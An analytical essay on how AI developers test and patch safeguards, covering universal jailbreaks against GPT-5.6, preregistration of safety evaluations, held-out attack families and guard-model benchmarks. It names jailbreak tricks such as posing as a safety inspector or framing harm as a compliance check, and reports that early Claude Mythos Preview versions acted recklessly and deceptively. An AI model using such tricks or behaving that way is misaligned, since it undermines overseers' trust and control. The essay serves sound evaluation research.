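OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) records a longer campaign, in which four private organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI patched the system as their reports came in and mitigated all their findings before launch. Meanwhile, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in each of several rounds of attack and repair, often within hours. These jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks the institute reported,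 but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

That forecast is more informative than the count of repairs. If every round of new attacks succeeds, the next probably will too, even when the developer has fixed everything found so far. The results show that the repairs hadn't removed the underlying weakness. But the institute had help that real attackers lack, including the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and immediate feedback on what the classifiers flagged, so the results don't show how long an ordinary criminal would need.

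Between these two releases, OpenAI also changed how it forecasts how often a new model will break its content rules. It makes these forecasts by having the model answer real past conversations. OpenAI had hoped to compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release, but it had changed the method so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It disclosed this and said it would prioritize such checks in future cards. Running a copy of the old method alongside the new one would have preserved the comparison.

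By September 2026 OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which it called significantly more robust than its predecessors on the basis of offline tests and a programme of jailbreak "testing and remediation". OpenAI found that, on its own collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and the main GPT-5.6 model refused 59 percent. A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. But the more the collection overlaps with the attacks OpenAI used in building Astra's defences, the less the gap shows about how Astra would handle new jailbreaks.

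### Claude Mythos Preview

The same difficulty arises when the concern is a model's own behaviour rather than an outside attacker. In April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The model was so capable that the company had introduced a 24-hour review of its behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely. The early version passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

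Some of the early versions then misbehaved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only during this monitored use, after the review. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions. Anthropic described the final model as greatly improved but did not think reckless and deceptive behaviour had disappeared completely.

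In the system card, Anthropic states that its evaluations used the final snapshot of the model unless it says otherwise, and that its account of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) also draws on earlier snapshots. This is good practice because readers can see which version each finding concerns. But the early and final versions were judged on different kinds of evidence. Long, unscripted work inside the company exposed the early versions' faults, while the final snapshot went through the formal tests and necessarily had less internal use, since the card was published only six weeks after the first internal release.

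Less time in use matters a great deal when incidents are rare. Suppose an early version did something seriously wrong in one of every 10,000 sessions, and staff have used the final version for 5,000 sessions without an incident. Even if the final version is no better, there is a 61 percent chance of seeing no incidents in that many sessions. Staff would need about 30,000 sessions without an incident to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 10,000. Comparing versions this way would require a developer to publish each snapshot's incidents and how much it was used.

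A developer can partly make up for the final snapshot's lack of use by testing it in situations from real work. One of the card's tests for destructive actions does this with transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This method can cover many more situations than six weeks of use would, but a model may act differently when continuing a transcript it didn't produce than when doing the whole task itself. In a later report on security incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviour before release "remains challenging".

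Developers can also change safeguards after publishing a model's card. Anthropic published Claude Fable 5's card in June 2026 and later altered one of the model's safeguards. It rewrote the card's descriptions to match, removed a footnote about models with the earlier safeguard, and listed the edits in a changelog. The changelog works like a dated amendment to a trial protocol, but it contains no new results for the new safeguard.

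### Reporting results before and after mitigation

FAR.AI, a research organisation that red-teamed ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for OpenAI, argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should publish test results from before and after they add safeguards. Results from the unprotected model show what an attacker could obtain by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. Results from the protected model show whether the safeguards work, including under deliberate attack. If developers publish only the results from the protected model, it may look safe just because it lacks the knowledge to be dangerous, and the same safeguards may then fail on a more capable successor.

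When FAR.AI compared the leading companies' reports in early 2025, OpenAI had published results from both before and after mitigation for its o1 model. Anthropic had published only results from before mitigation for Claude 3.5, and Google only results from after mitigation for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1.

FAR.AI also tried the idea on four models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70 to 75 percent of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When FAR.AI rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50 percent and o1 with less than 15 percent, so two models with similar knowledge posed quite different risks. This was only a demonstration, as FAR.AI chose its risk thresholds arbitrarily and, without access to the unprotected models, had to use questions mild enough not to trigger refusals.

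A patching campaign has more than one "before", because the developer tests the system without safeguards, with the original safeguards and with the patched ones. OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 shows why each is worth reporting. The company spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. These are the shares of tasks that OpenAI reports the model solved:

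| Conditions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the safeguards before the patch | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the safeguards after the patch | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities, so an attacker who got past the safeguards could have used nearly all of them. Comparing the second row with the third shows that the original safeguards already stopped most of the attack, and the patch stopped the rest. A reader who saw only the last row would miss both findings and might mistake 0 percent for the success rate of jailbreaks in general.

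FAR.AI's proposal alone does not solve the problem of replays, because a developer can report both figures and still measure the second using attacks it has already patched. The table does not include the success rate of the best jailbreak that a new search of the same size would find against the patched safeguards. OpenAI plans to keep its automated search running while GPT-5.6 is in use, so it could produce that figure.

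### The case for continuous patching

OpenAI and Anthropic both defend working with testers continuously instead of commissioning a single examination before release. One reason is speed, as the one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent shows. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) adds that testers who work on a system for months come to understand it deeply and find more complex flaws. Anthropic gave the British and American government teams successive versions of its classifiers, before and after release, along with design documents and the classifiers' scores. After the teams found one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to remove a whole class of weakness instead of patching only that attack. OpenAI also says that continuing collaborations can yield more than one-off evaluations before release.

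The published cases support this as far as discovering weaknesses is concerned. A single two-week examination seems unlikely to have produced the changes to OpenAI's monitoring between May and August 2025, or Anthropic's redesign. A developer that refused to patch until testing was over would also waste its testers' time, because they would keep finding the same weaknesses and might never reach the ones behind them.

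Testers find flaws more easily when they can see the monitor's reasoning, work without fear of a ban and get a new version every few days. But these conditions make it harder to prove anything about the final version. If testers spend three days on each of ten versions, for example, the last one has had only three days of testing. Proof requires a confirmatory test on a frozen version, with a record of how many people attacked it and for how long.

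Testers could work with the developer to find and patch flaws for two months, then spend two weeks attacking a frozen version. Their experience with the system would make this last stage a harder test than newcomers could provide. OpenAI seems to have intended something similar for GPT-5.5 when it sent the institute an updated version to verify. For this to work, the institute would have needed a correctly configured version and enough time before launch.

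A final stage delays the release. If testers find a serious flaw in the last week, the developer must either release a system with a known weakness or patch it and start the stage again. A developer could also object that it will keep patching the "final" version after release, so the test result will soon be out of date.

That objection is strongest when the safety claim is about the developer's ability to keep up with attackers, as in the example by Clymer and colleagues. But such a claim needs evidence from after the release. Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its ASL-3 systems to be available on at most 10–20% of days. If it published the dates when each such jailbreak became public and stopped working, anyone could compare this prediction with the record, though the record would omit jailbreaks that their finders kept secret.

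## Preregistration of AI evaluations, its use and its effects

When OpenAI measured whether ChatGPT Agent raised novices' quiz scores, it decided what would count as a large effect before it saw the results. Readers know this only from the company's own account, written afterwards. Preregistration would have let them check it by comparing the report with a dated plan that the evaluators had deposited.

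### What a plan for a safety evaluation must fix

A vague plan gives evaluators nearly as much freedom as no plan. The table shows what a usable plan might contain for the assistant from the first section, whose developer wants to claim a failure rate below 1 percent.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The exact model, filter, monitor and instructions, each with a version number. Any change makes a new version. |
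| Claim | Fewer than 1 percent of attack prompts from a described pool produce a harmful answer. |
| Items | 408 prompts drawn at random from the pool, new ones for each version, with one try per prompt. |
| Scorer | A named judge model with fixed instructions. Two experts who don't know the version settle unclear cases. |
| Threshold | A version passes if none of the 408 answers is harmful. |
| Exclusions | Only attempts where the server returned no answer, which the evaluators repeat. |
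| Patches | At most three versions may take this test. |
| After a failure | The developer may patch and submit the next version. After three failures it reports that the claim failed. |

The number 408 comes from dividing a 5 percent risk of a false pass equally among three versions, which allows 1.67 percent for each. A system that fails on 1 percent of attacks has about a 1.67 percent chance of going through 408 attempts without a failure.

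Excluding answers after seeing the results can invalidate the calculation. Suppose one of the 408 answers is harmful, and the evaluators then decide that the prompt was ambiguous and drop it. If they would do this whenever there was a single failure, a system with a 1 percent failure rate would pass 8.5 percent of the time instead of 1.7 percent.

Good systems would also often miss the threshold in the table. A system that fails on only 0.1 percent of attacks would pass about 66 percent of the time. If the developer planned 773 attempts and allowed up to two failures, the same system would pass 96 percent of the time, with no change in the risk of a false pass. Either rule is fine if the developer chooses it beforehand. A developer who started with the first rule, saw a failure and switched to the second would raise the risk of a false pass to 2.8 percent per version.

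The limit on patches applies only to versions that take the confirmatory test. Engineers can patch as often as they like against other attacks. The plan also has to cover what happens after the third failure. Otherwise, a developer could register a second plan for the same product with another 5 percent chance of a false pass, which would bring the combined chance to nearly 10 percent. The simplest safeguard is for the developer to promise to list every earlier plan and its result in any later report.

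### PREP-Eval, step by step

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose what they believe is the first standard procedure for AI evaluations that includes preregistration. It has six phases, and evaluators register their plan at the end of the third:

1. **Goals.** The evaluators state why they are testing, identify the system and its version, and define success in technical terms, such as how wide a confidence interval they will accept. They also list their resources, constraints, assumptions and contingency plans.
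2. **Design.** They compare the available methods, justify their choice (popularity is not a good enough reason) and specify the analysis.
3. **Plan.** They write up the stages, timetable and expected outputs, collect comments, and deposit the plan in a time-stamped repository without its sensitive details.
4. **Data collection.** They run a pilot, record any changes it leads to, and then run the full test.
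5. **Analysis.** They look through the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. **Conclusions.** They publish or file a final report next to the original plan and explain every deviation.

For the assistant, the first three phases would produce most of the table above. But Carro and colleagues leave out how to turn a result into a release decision, because the acceptable error rate depends on the use. In their example, a 1 percent error rate may be tolerable in an image classifier and catastrophic in a self-driving car. A developer with a safety claim would therefore have to add the release threshold and the consequences of failing.

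The protocol's provision for systems that are tested repeatedly applies directly to patching. It suggests that organisations specify at the start which tests they will use to track progress during development and which they will use to judge the final model. This separates exploratory from confirmatory tests before anyone knows which ones the system will do well on.

In the fifth phase, evaluators explore the data and may adjust the analysis plan before they carry it out, which is a weakness for confirmatory work. Recording the adjustment lets readers discount the result, but it doesn't restore the stated error rate. For a safety claim, it would be better to run the registered analysis first and explore the data afterwards.

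Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases, including an attempt to make GPT-3 produce false statements. They applied it retrospectively to five existing studies and invented the sixth. The cases suggest that the protocol suits quite different evaluations, and they show which details the original papers left out. They can't show whether preregistering the five studies would have changed their results.

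They also advise against using the protocol for very short projects, pure exploration or routine tests whose methods and decision rules are already settled. The last weeks before a launch leave little time, which is a reason to register the final test before red-teaming starts.

### How common preregistration is

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". This is a researcher's impression, and there seems to be no good count of how many evaluations are preregistered.

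The closest figure to a count of preregistered AI evaluations comes from *Evaluation Cards*, whose reporting system gathers published results on 635 benchmarks. Its field for a preregistration link was empty for all 635. But nobody had searched for registrations, so the field could have been empty even if many evaluators had registered plans. The researchers designed the system to collect what appears in published results. They deliberately left decisions made before or during a test to separate registers, which they hope to link to once those exist. The figure also counts benchmarks, whereas people would normally register a particular evaluation that uses one.

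According to the same paper, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test for 96.5 percent of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outside party had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, and the outside parties' entries contained 16.6 percent of them on average. A reader with a registered plan for one of these tests would often be unable to tell whether the evaluators had followed it.

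Some preregistration is not public. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it registers plans in advance to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality. People more often recommend preregistration for honesty than for speed, but it could save time if writing a plan helps a team notice before it starts that it has too few test items.

### What official guidance asks for

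Government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union cooperate through an international measurement network, which the UK institute coordinates in 2026. UK AISI reports that members agree, among other principles, that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. NIST (2026) traces this early consensus to a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It says the consensus reflects much of the US government's work, including a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations that was then open for comment.

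The network finished its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in summer 2026, according to UK AISI (2026). This is the NAAIMES document with the guidance that testers should keep 20 to 30 percent of items for a single final measurement. It complements the US draft with advice for outside evaluators and follows the same order, covering objectives and the choice of evaluation before the protocol, the code and the runs.

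Stating a test's purpose first is useful, but it constrains evaluators much less than preregistration does. A developer could declare that a test concerns resistance to cyber misuse and still choose the threshold, exclusions and number of retests after seeing the scores. Splitting the items, as NAAIMES advises, protects the final measurement from tuning but doesn't give readers a dated record of what the developer would have counted as failure.

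Under *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a study that documents its design but omits preregistration and disclosure fails one of the validity criteria, even if its causal reasoning is otherwise sound. Carro and colleagues cite a set of recommendations that treats preregistration as a gold standard, and a similar proposal for chemical and biological benchmarks. They note that such documents give few details on how to preregister.

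*2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes Evals-consensus, a project to find out what specialists from government, industry, academia and evaluation practice agree on. It follows a preregistered protocol and uses the Delphi method, in which participants answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Evaluators can learn from this agreement what their colleagues will expect of them, but it is not evidence that a practice makes results more accurate.

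### Two preregistered studies

In Gringras's study of scaffolds, two of the three scaffolds lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points on average. With about 60,000 scored answers, those drops were statistically significant, so a researcher without a plan could have reported that the scaffolds made models less safe, or could equally have called the drops negligible. Gringras had registered a two-point equivalence margin in advance, which determined how to describe them.

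Gringras lists 29 decisions that an analyst could reasonably have made differently. Varying only nine of them gives 384 versions of the analysis.

Registration did not prevent exploration either. After seeing the main results, Gringras suspected that the third scaffold had lowered scores partly by changing the format of the questions, because it dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the pieces it handed out. Gringras then ran another 4,400 evaluations to examine the effect of format. Removing the options from otherwise identical questions changed measured scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so the change can't be attributed to format alone. Gringras fixed the design of this experiment before collecting its data, but still labels it exploratory because the idea came from the earlier results. A developer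 who retests a patched system could label the retest in the same way.

The second study isn't about safety, but its rules are close to those a patching campaign needs. In *AEGIX PULSE*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) tested a commercial system that writes social-media posts. They worried that a team improving a system might keep changing the system, the data or the scoring until the result looked good. So before the formal experiment they fixed the 96 tasks, the judge, the scoring rules and the stopping criteria. They limited how many times they could modify the system, and kept every failed attempt. They also ruled out tuning a later version on the formal tasks and then presenting those tasks again as independent confirmation. The developer in the first section reused its 299 prompts in this way.

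Giving the system a profile of the user's brand raised ratings of brand consistency by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and keeping the original context during revisions raised ratings of faithfulness to the task by 0.29. After correction for testing several hypotheses, the *p*-values were 0.12 and 0.24, so neither gain was significant. Zhao and colleagues still call the findings "encouraging", since preregistration doesn't control how researchers describe their results. But they report the lack of significance, and preregistration kept them from quietly changing the system and rerunning the same tasks until one of the gains became significant.

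Neither study has a matching unregistered study to compare it with, so they don't measure how much preregistration changes results. Carro and colleagues cite research from other fields in which preregistration tends to reduce false positives. But the COMPare project showed in medicine that somebody has to check the reports against the plans, and nobody seems to have that job for AI evaluations.

### Whether red-teaming can be registered

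A preregistered plan for a safety test can specify the conditions and the decision rule while leaving the choice of attacks open. Good red-teamers follow hunches, so a list of attacks written in advance would make them worse at their work. This is probably the most common worry about preregistering safety tests, and leaving the attacks open addresses it.

For example, a developer could commit to giving six experts 40 hours each with a frozen version. The experts could try anything they like in that time, and they would see the monitor's verdicts but not its reasoning. The version would fail if any expert found a single method that gets useful answers to at least eight of ten listed questions, as judged by two outside specialists.

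Such a rule would have made some of the records in the previous section easier to interpret. The UK institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak in an earlier version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, but readers can't tell how many hours OpenAI would have considered enough. If OpenAI had registered a figure beforehand, readers could tell whether the safeguards passed.

Carro and colleagues want to go further and use red-teaming to estimate risk, based on the probability and impact of the problems found, rather than to find as many problems as possible. That suits a final test. During development, finding as many problems as possible seems more valuable, for the reasons given in the first section. A risk estimate would also be hard to interpret if the search changed direction after every success.

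The plan still can't determine how inventive the experts will be. Six strong attackers or six weak ones could satisfy the same wording, so the developer should at least register how it will recruit them and what past achievements it will require. A related complaint is that registration prevents exploration altogether. Carro and colleagues respond by pointing out that evaluators may depart from a plan as long as they explain why. This fully answers the complaint for exploratory work, but a departure after the results are in weakens the final pass-or-fail result as confirmatory evidence, however good the explanation.

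### Secret plans and late plans

A detailed public plan could help the people it is meant to constrain, because engineers can patch against the attacks it describes. The text may also end up in a later model's training data, and plans for weapons-related tests could reveal dangerous information.

Evaluators can keep a plan secret during a test and still prove that they wrote it beforehand. They put the plan in a file and run it through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single word produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct another file that produces the same string. The evaluators publish the string before the test and the file afterwards, and anyone can then recompute the string to check that it matches. They should add some random characters to the file before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could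 guess a short plan and test each guess against the string.

A hash has a weakness of its own, which is that it doesn't prove there was only one plan. A developer could publish 20 strings with 20 different thresholds and open only the one that its system met. Depositing the plan with a trusted outsider avoids this, and Carro and colleagues allow for private registration with a secure third party or a review board. The public part can then be quite short. The threshold, the number of versions and the consequences of failure reveal nothing about the attacks, so there is rarely a good reason to hide them. (How to keep the test items themselves secret is a separate problem.)

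It is harder to check in AI than in medicine that a plan was registered before the results were known. A medical trial takes years, so a plan registered before the first patient joins must come before the results. An AI evaluator can run 408 prompts in an afternoon, see that the system passes, and then register the plan. Carro and colleagues call this "post-registration" and think public comment discourages it, because reviewers may ask for changes the evaluator can no longer make.

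A stronger protection is to register a plan before the system exists. Researchers could develop an analysis on current models, register it, and commit to running it on the next model a company releases. They can't know yet which version that will be, but they can register a rule for choosing it, such as the first version open to the public. A developer could likewise register the final test of its own red-teaming campaign before the first round. At that point nobody knows what the final version will be, so they can't have tested it.

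### When the registered measure is bad

A registered measure can still be the wrong one, and both studies above had this problem. Gringras's original sycophancy questions turned out to test factual recall. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the judge model was fairly consistent when it scored the same text repeatedly, but human reviewers did not consistently find effects in the same direction. The reviewers also often disagreed with one another, so it isn't clear whose ratings were the better measure.

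A preregistered plan can even make the problem worse if evaluators feel obliged to rely on a measure they no longer trust. They can instead switch to a better measure if they also report the registered one and explain the change, as Gringras did.

The replacement's value depends on what the evaluators knew when they chose it. Suppose they discover that the judge counts polite refusals as harmful answers. If they find this while checking answers from an old version, they can correct the judge, amend the plan and still run a confirmatory test on the new version. If they find it while looking for a reason why the new version failed, the correction may be just as sensible, but they were searching only for errors that made the new version look worse, and probably would not have looked as hard for harmful answers that the judge had missed. They then need to test the new version on a new set of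 prompts, scored by the corrected judge, before they can count it as a pass.

Evaluators can catch many of these faults earlier. PREP-Eval places the pilot after registration, but a team can run one beforehand on a version it has already retired, with prompts it won't use again. If experts score about a hundred of the answers, the team can see whether they agree with the judge and with each other before the plan commits it to relying on the judge.

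## Held-out tests of the final version

A developer can register a final test of 408 prompts and still learn little from it if the prompts only reword attacks that its engineers have already patched. Held-out items must have played no part in shaping the system, and some must also differ in kind from the known attacks, because some future attacks will too.

### Splitting attacks by family

Suppose red-teamers have collected 200 prompts that defeat version 1. The prompts fall into ten families of 20, each relying on one trick, such as writing the request in code or posing as a safety inspector. The developer gives half the prompts to its engineers and keeps the rest for the final test. After the engineers make their patch, the tricks they have seen work 5 percent of the time, while the other tricks still work 60 percent of the time.

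| | Random split | Split by family |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers get | About 10 prompts from each of the 10 families | All 20 prompts from 5 families |
| Final test uses | The remaining prompts from the same 10 families | The other 5 families |
| Attack success rate in the final test | 5% | 60% |

Both results are accurate. The random split measures how well the system resists new examples of known tricks, and the family split measures how well it resists new tricks. The two can differ a lot: when Anthropic trained a model on scenarios similar to its honeypots, the model's honeypot score improved but its results on a wider audit did not. A developer can measure both by holding out a few whole families and a random share of the examples from the others.

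Reserving whole families of tricks for the final test prevents engineers from fixing the weaknesses those tricks expose. An outside group can avoid this problem by inventing new tricks for the test instead.

A hundred prompts from five families also provide much less evidence about new tricks than a hundred prompts from different families would. If none of the five tricks worked, the developer could say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 45 percent of new tricks would work, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. This bound assumes that the five are a fair sample of what attackers will invent. To get it below 10 percent, the developer would need to test 29 families without a success.

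Items can also be related through a shared scenario or author. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) tested a safety filter that learns from users' error reports. They kept all examples derived from one base scenario on the same side of the split. Splitting by author helps because a filter can learn testers' habits of phrasing. Splitting by date imitates what happens after a release, as in Anthropic's experiment with old and new red-teaming prompts, though later attackers often reuse old tricks.

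When items are related in several ways, the developer can link any two that share a scenario, a trick or a source prompt, and keep each linked group together. If nearly all the items end up in one group, the developer needs to write new ones.

Labels make this sorting easier. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 tasks that tempt computer-using agents into harm, each labelled with one of ten risk categories and one of ten attack strategies. In its tests, a strategy could fail almost completely against one model and succeed over 80 percent of the time against another, so holding out only one strategy could give a misleading result.

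### BraveGuard's outside benchmarks

In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained guard models to read the record of an agent's work and decide whether the agent did anything unsafe. They searched recent research for attacks, turned them into 7,308 tasks, and ran an agent called OpenClaw on such tasks to produce training records. They chose which tasks to create next based on the guard's mistakes on a validation set of similar records. They reserved outside benchmarks for the end and did not use them to choose a version or look for hard cases.

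These are the results for one of the guards:

| Benchmark | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AgentHazard-Strongest, with four different models running the agent | 81–90% |
| ATBench-500 | 86.4% |
| ASSE-Safety | 67.4% |
| R-Judge | 57.8% |

AgentHazard was a less independent test than the others. Seven of its nine authors also worked on BraveGuard, and the two projects share names for several risks and attacks, including "Security Audit Gaslighting", in which an attacker presents a harmful step as a compliance check. The training records and the AgentHazard test records both came from OpenClaw. Even if the test items were kept out of the training data, as the paper reports, they may still reflect the same people's ideas of what an attack looks like.

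The guard did equally well on ATBench, which comes from another group, so shared authors probably don't explain most of the good result. It may have scored lower on the last two benchmarks because their risks or record formats were unfamiliar, or because they use different standards for what counts as unsafe.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show how often a guard raises false alarms. The published percentages imply that the guard wrongly flagged about 80 percent of R-Judge's safe records. They also imply that 244 of the 263 AgentHazard-Strongest runs were unsafe when Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the agent. A guard that flagged every run would therefore have scored 92.8 percent, higher than BraveGuard. A held-out set for a monitor needs plenty of safe cases, and the developer should report errors on safe and unsafe cases separately.

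### Enmo Safety's change of scorer

Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, built a harness that adds safety instructions to a model's prompt, marks untrusted text as data and blocks some answers. A second model proposed changes to the harness after reading failures, and a change was kept only if it passed a test on separate development items.

Partway through the study, the researchers found two faults in their scoring. The judge had counted summaries as obeying a hidden instruction when they only mentioned it. A crude refusal detector had also labelled the answers to harmless requests, and it agreed with the judge barely more often than chance. The researchers corrected the scoring, stated that the earlier results could not be compared with later ones, and drew 290 held-out items that no earlier step had used. They then tested each model once with the existing harness,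 version 12, and once without it.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no harness | Unsafe answers, version 12 | Harmless requests refused, no harness | Harmless requests refused, version 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.3% | 1.9% | 13.3% | 5.3% |

None of the differences between results with and without the harness was statistically significant. Of the 290 items, 215 were attacks. With the harness, unsafe answers to these attacks fell from six to one for Haiku and from five to four for GPT-5.3-Codex. Even with only one failure in 215 independent attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.2 percent at 95 percent confidence.

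The corrected judge also changed an earlier finding. In the previous round, the harness appeared to cut the rate of successful prompt injections against GPT-5.3-Codex from 18 to 10 percent. On the held-out items, the model followed no injections with or without the harness, and Khan and colleagues concluded that the earlier gap was largely a scoring error. NAAIMES advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for everything they compare. A developer that has kept the old answers can also rescore them with the new judge to make the two rounds comparable again.

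The researchers also tested a redesigned harness that had already failed on the development items. With this harness, GPT-5.3-Codex gave no unsafe answers on the held-out set, but they kept their decision to reject it and said that confirming it would take another unseen set. Adopting it because of this result would have meant using the held-out set to choose between versions.

This held-out set had new requests, but its weakness was that all five of its jailbreaks had appeared in earlier tests. The researchers had wrapped some of the requests in these standard jailbreaks, and 40 of the 290 items came from just eight requests. Their first round had shown why new jailbreaks matter. They had not used the fiction jailbreak while developing the harness, and in the test it worked on Haiku 13.3 percent of the time with the harness and never without it, although the sample was tiny.

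### How held-out items leak

A set can stop being held out in at least five ways:

| Leak | How it happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated scores | The developer tests many versions on the same items and keeps the best | Report only pass or fail, and limit the number of versions beforehand |
| Training data | The items, or close copies, get into the data | Keep them offline and search the training data for them |
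| Shared authors | The same people write the training attacks and the test | Commission items from people who have not worked on the system |
| Staff who see failures | Engineers read the failed transcripts and patch those weaknesses | Give engineers only the verdict until the items retire |
| Recognisable format | The system has learned what this kind of test looks like | Use several formats, some of them realistic, and report each separately |

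Kim and colleagues ran their fixed test set after every update, which is a reasonable way to plot improvement over time, and reported the final day's results. A developer who instead released the version from the best-scoring day would have used the test set to choose it.

A published breakdown of the results can compromise the next version's test. Feng and colleagues used AgentHazard-Strongest to show how much each part of BraveGuard's method contributed, with accuracy rising from 26 to 58, 75 and 84 percent. They also reported that the guard did worse on data theft and policy breaches. Anyone building a successor now knows what raises the score on this benchmark and where the guard still fails.

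The format of test records can affect a guard's score as much as their content does. AgentDoG, a rival to BraveGuard, was trained on records formatted like those in ATBench. One version of AgentDoG classified 87.6 percent of ATBench records correctly, but only 64 to 81 percent of those from AgentHazard-Strongest. BraveGuard's developers think the shared format is the main reason AgentDoG scored higher than their guard on ATBench.

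To check for a leak, the holder of the test set can write new items of the same kinds and compare the system's results on the old and new items. If a system fails on 2 of 400 old items and 14 of 400 new ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the old items have probably leaked.

A workable rule is to retire an item from final tests once any of these things happens:

- Someone who can change the system sees the item or the system's answer to it.
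- The developer uses its result to choose between versions.
- Its text appears in public or in training data.

When a test item is retired, the rest of its linked group should be retired too, because an engineer who has seen one form of a scenario can patch the others. A test that reveals only "fail" until the first pass is an exception and can reuse its items for a planned number of versions, as an earlier section explained. Retired items are still useful for checking that old repairs work. The plan in the previous section, with three versions and 408 new prompts for each, would need 1,224 prompts before the campaign began.

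### Who holds the set and runs the test

The engineers who build the patches shouldn't keep the held-out test set, and neither should a manager whose bonus depends on the release date. A separate team inside the company is better, but an outside organisation has less reason to want the final version to pass.

The UK AI Security Institute recommends in its safeguard principles that developers use third parties either to gather evidence or to assess evidence the developer has gathered. For a final test, having the third party gather the evidence is much stronger, because a reviewer who only reads the developer's report can't easily tell whether earlier attempts failed. The institute also recommends that developers document several kinds of evidence, such as red-teaming and tests on fixed data sets, share their argument with relevant third parties for criticism, and possibly publish a redacted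 version.

Outside testers need access as well as independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors to have deep, secure access to confidential information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. It also finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries.

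Running the test can expose the prompts. If the holder sends them through the developer's ordinary service, they reach the developer's computers, where staff can read them and train a filter on them. The holder could run a copy of the system on secure machines, get an enforceable promise that the developer won't keep the prompts, or retire the set after one test.

The holder also has to confirm that it is testing the right version. A short trial with retired items would catch faults like the configuration problem that prevented the UK institute from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards. The holder can record a hash of the model and safeguard files and compare it with the hash of the files the company releases.

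### Final red-teaming by people

Skilled red-teamers invent their attacks as they go, so nobody can set aside their test items beforehand. A plan can instead specify the version to be tested and the hours of testing, as in the previous section's example of six experts working 40 hours each. The developer still has to decide whether to use people whose ideas have already shaped the patches.

Testers from earlier in the campaign know the system well, but engineers have already blocked many of their best ideas. A fresh team brings different ideas but may waste days learning what the others know. It seems sensible to use some of each and report the two groups' results separately. Both groups need new questions because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, people who test a system continuously will eventually face questions whose answers they already know.

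Suppose the six experts find no jailbreak in the frozen version. If discoveries arrive at a steady rate, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that experts like these would need more than about 80 hours per discovery on average (240 hours divided by 3). This is probably too favourable to the system, since testers get better with practice. The result is weaker if the developer counts people instead of hours, because up to 39 percent of similar experts might still succeed within 40 hours.

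Such figures mean little if the testers weren't trying hard. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, paying bonuses for success, dropping those who perform much worse than their peers, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer. To keep account bans from interrupting the search, testers would keep their accounts but be told when they would have lost them. The evaluators would then add a time penalty based on how long a separate team needs to get around the bans.

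A developer could check the testers' ability by secretly planting a known weakness in a second copy of the system. If the testers can't find it, their failure to find others is weak evidence of safety.

### Bug bounties with a fixed challenge

A bounty can attract people a developer would never think of hiring. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in the Codex Desktop app. A single prompt had to get answers to all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Entrants therefore knew in advance which product they were attacking and what would count as success, much as in a registered plan.

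The terms don't specify how much effort testers will put in or guarantee that the safeguards will stay the same during testing. A confidentiality agreement covers all prompts and findings. If nobody claims the prize, outsiders can't tell whether experts spent 50 hours or 5,000 hours trying to break the safeguards.

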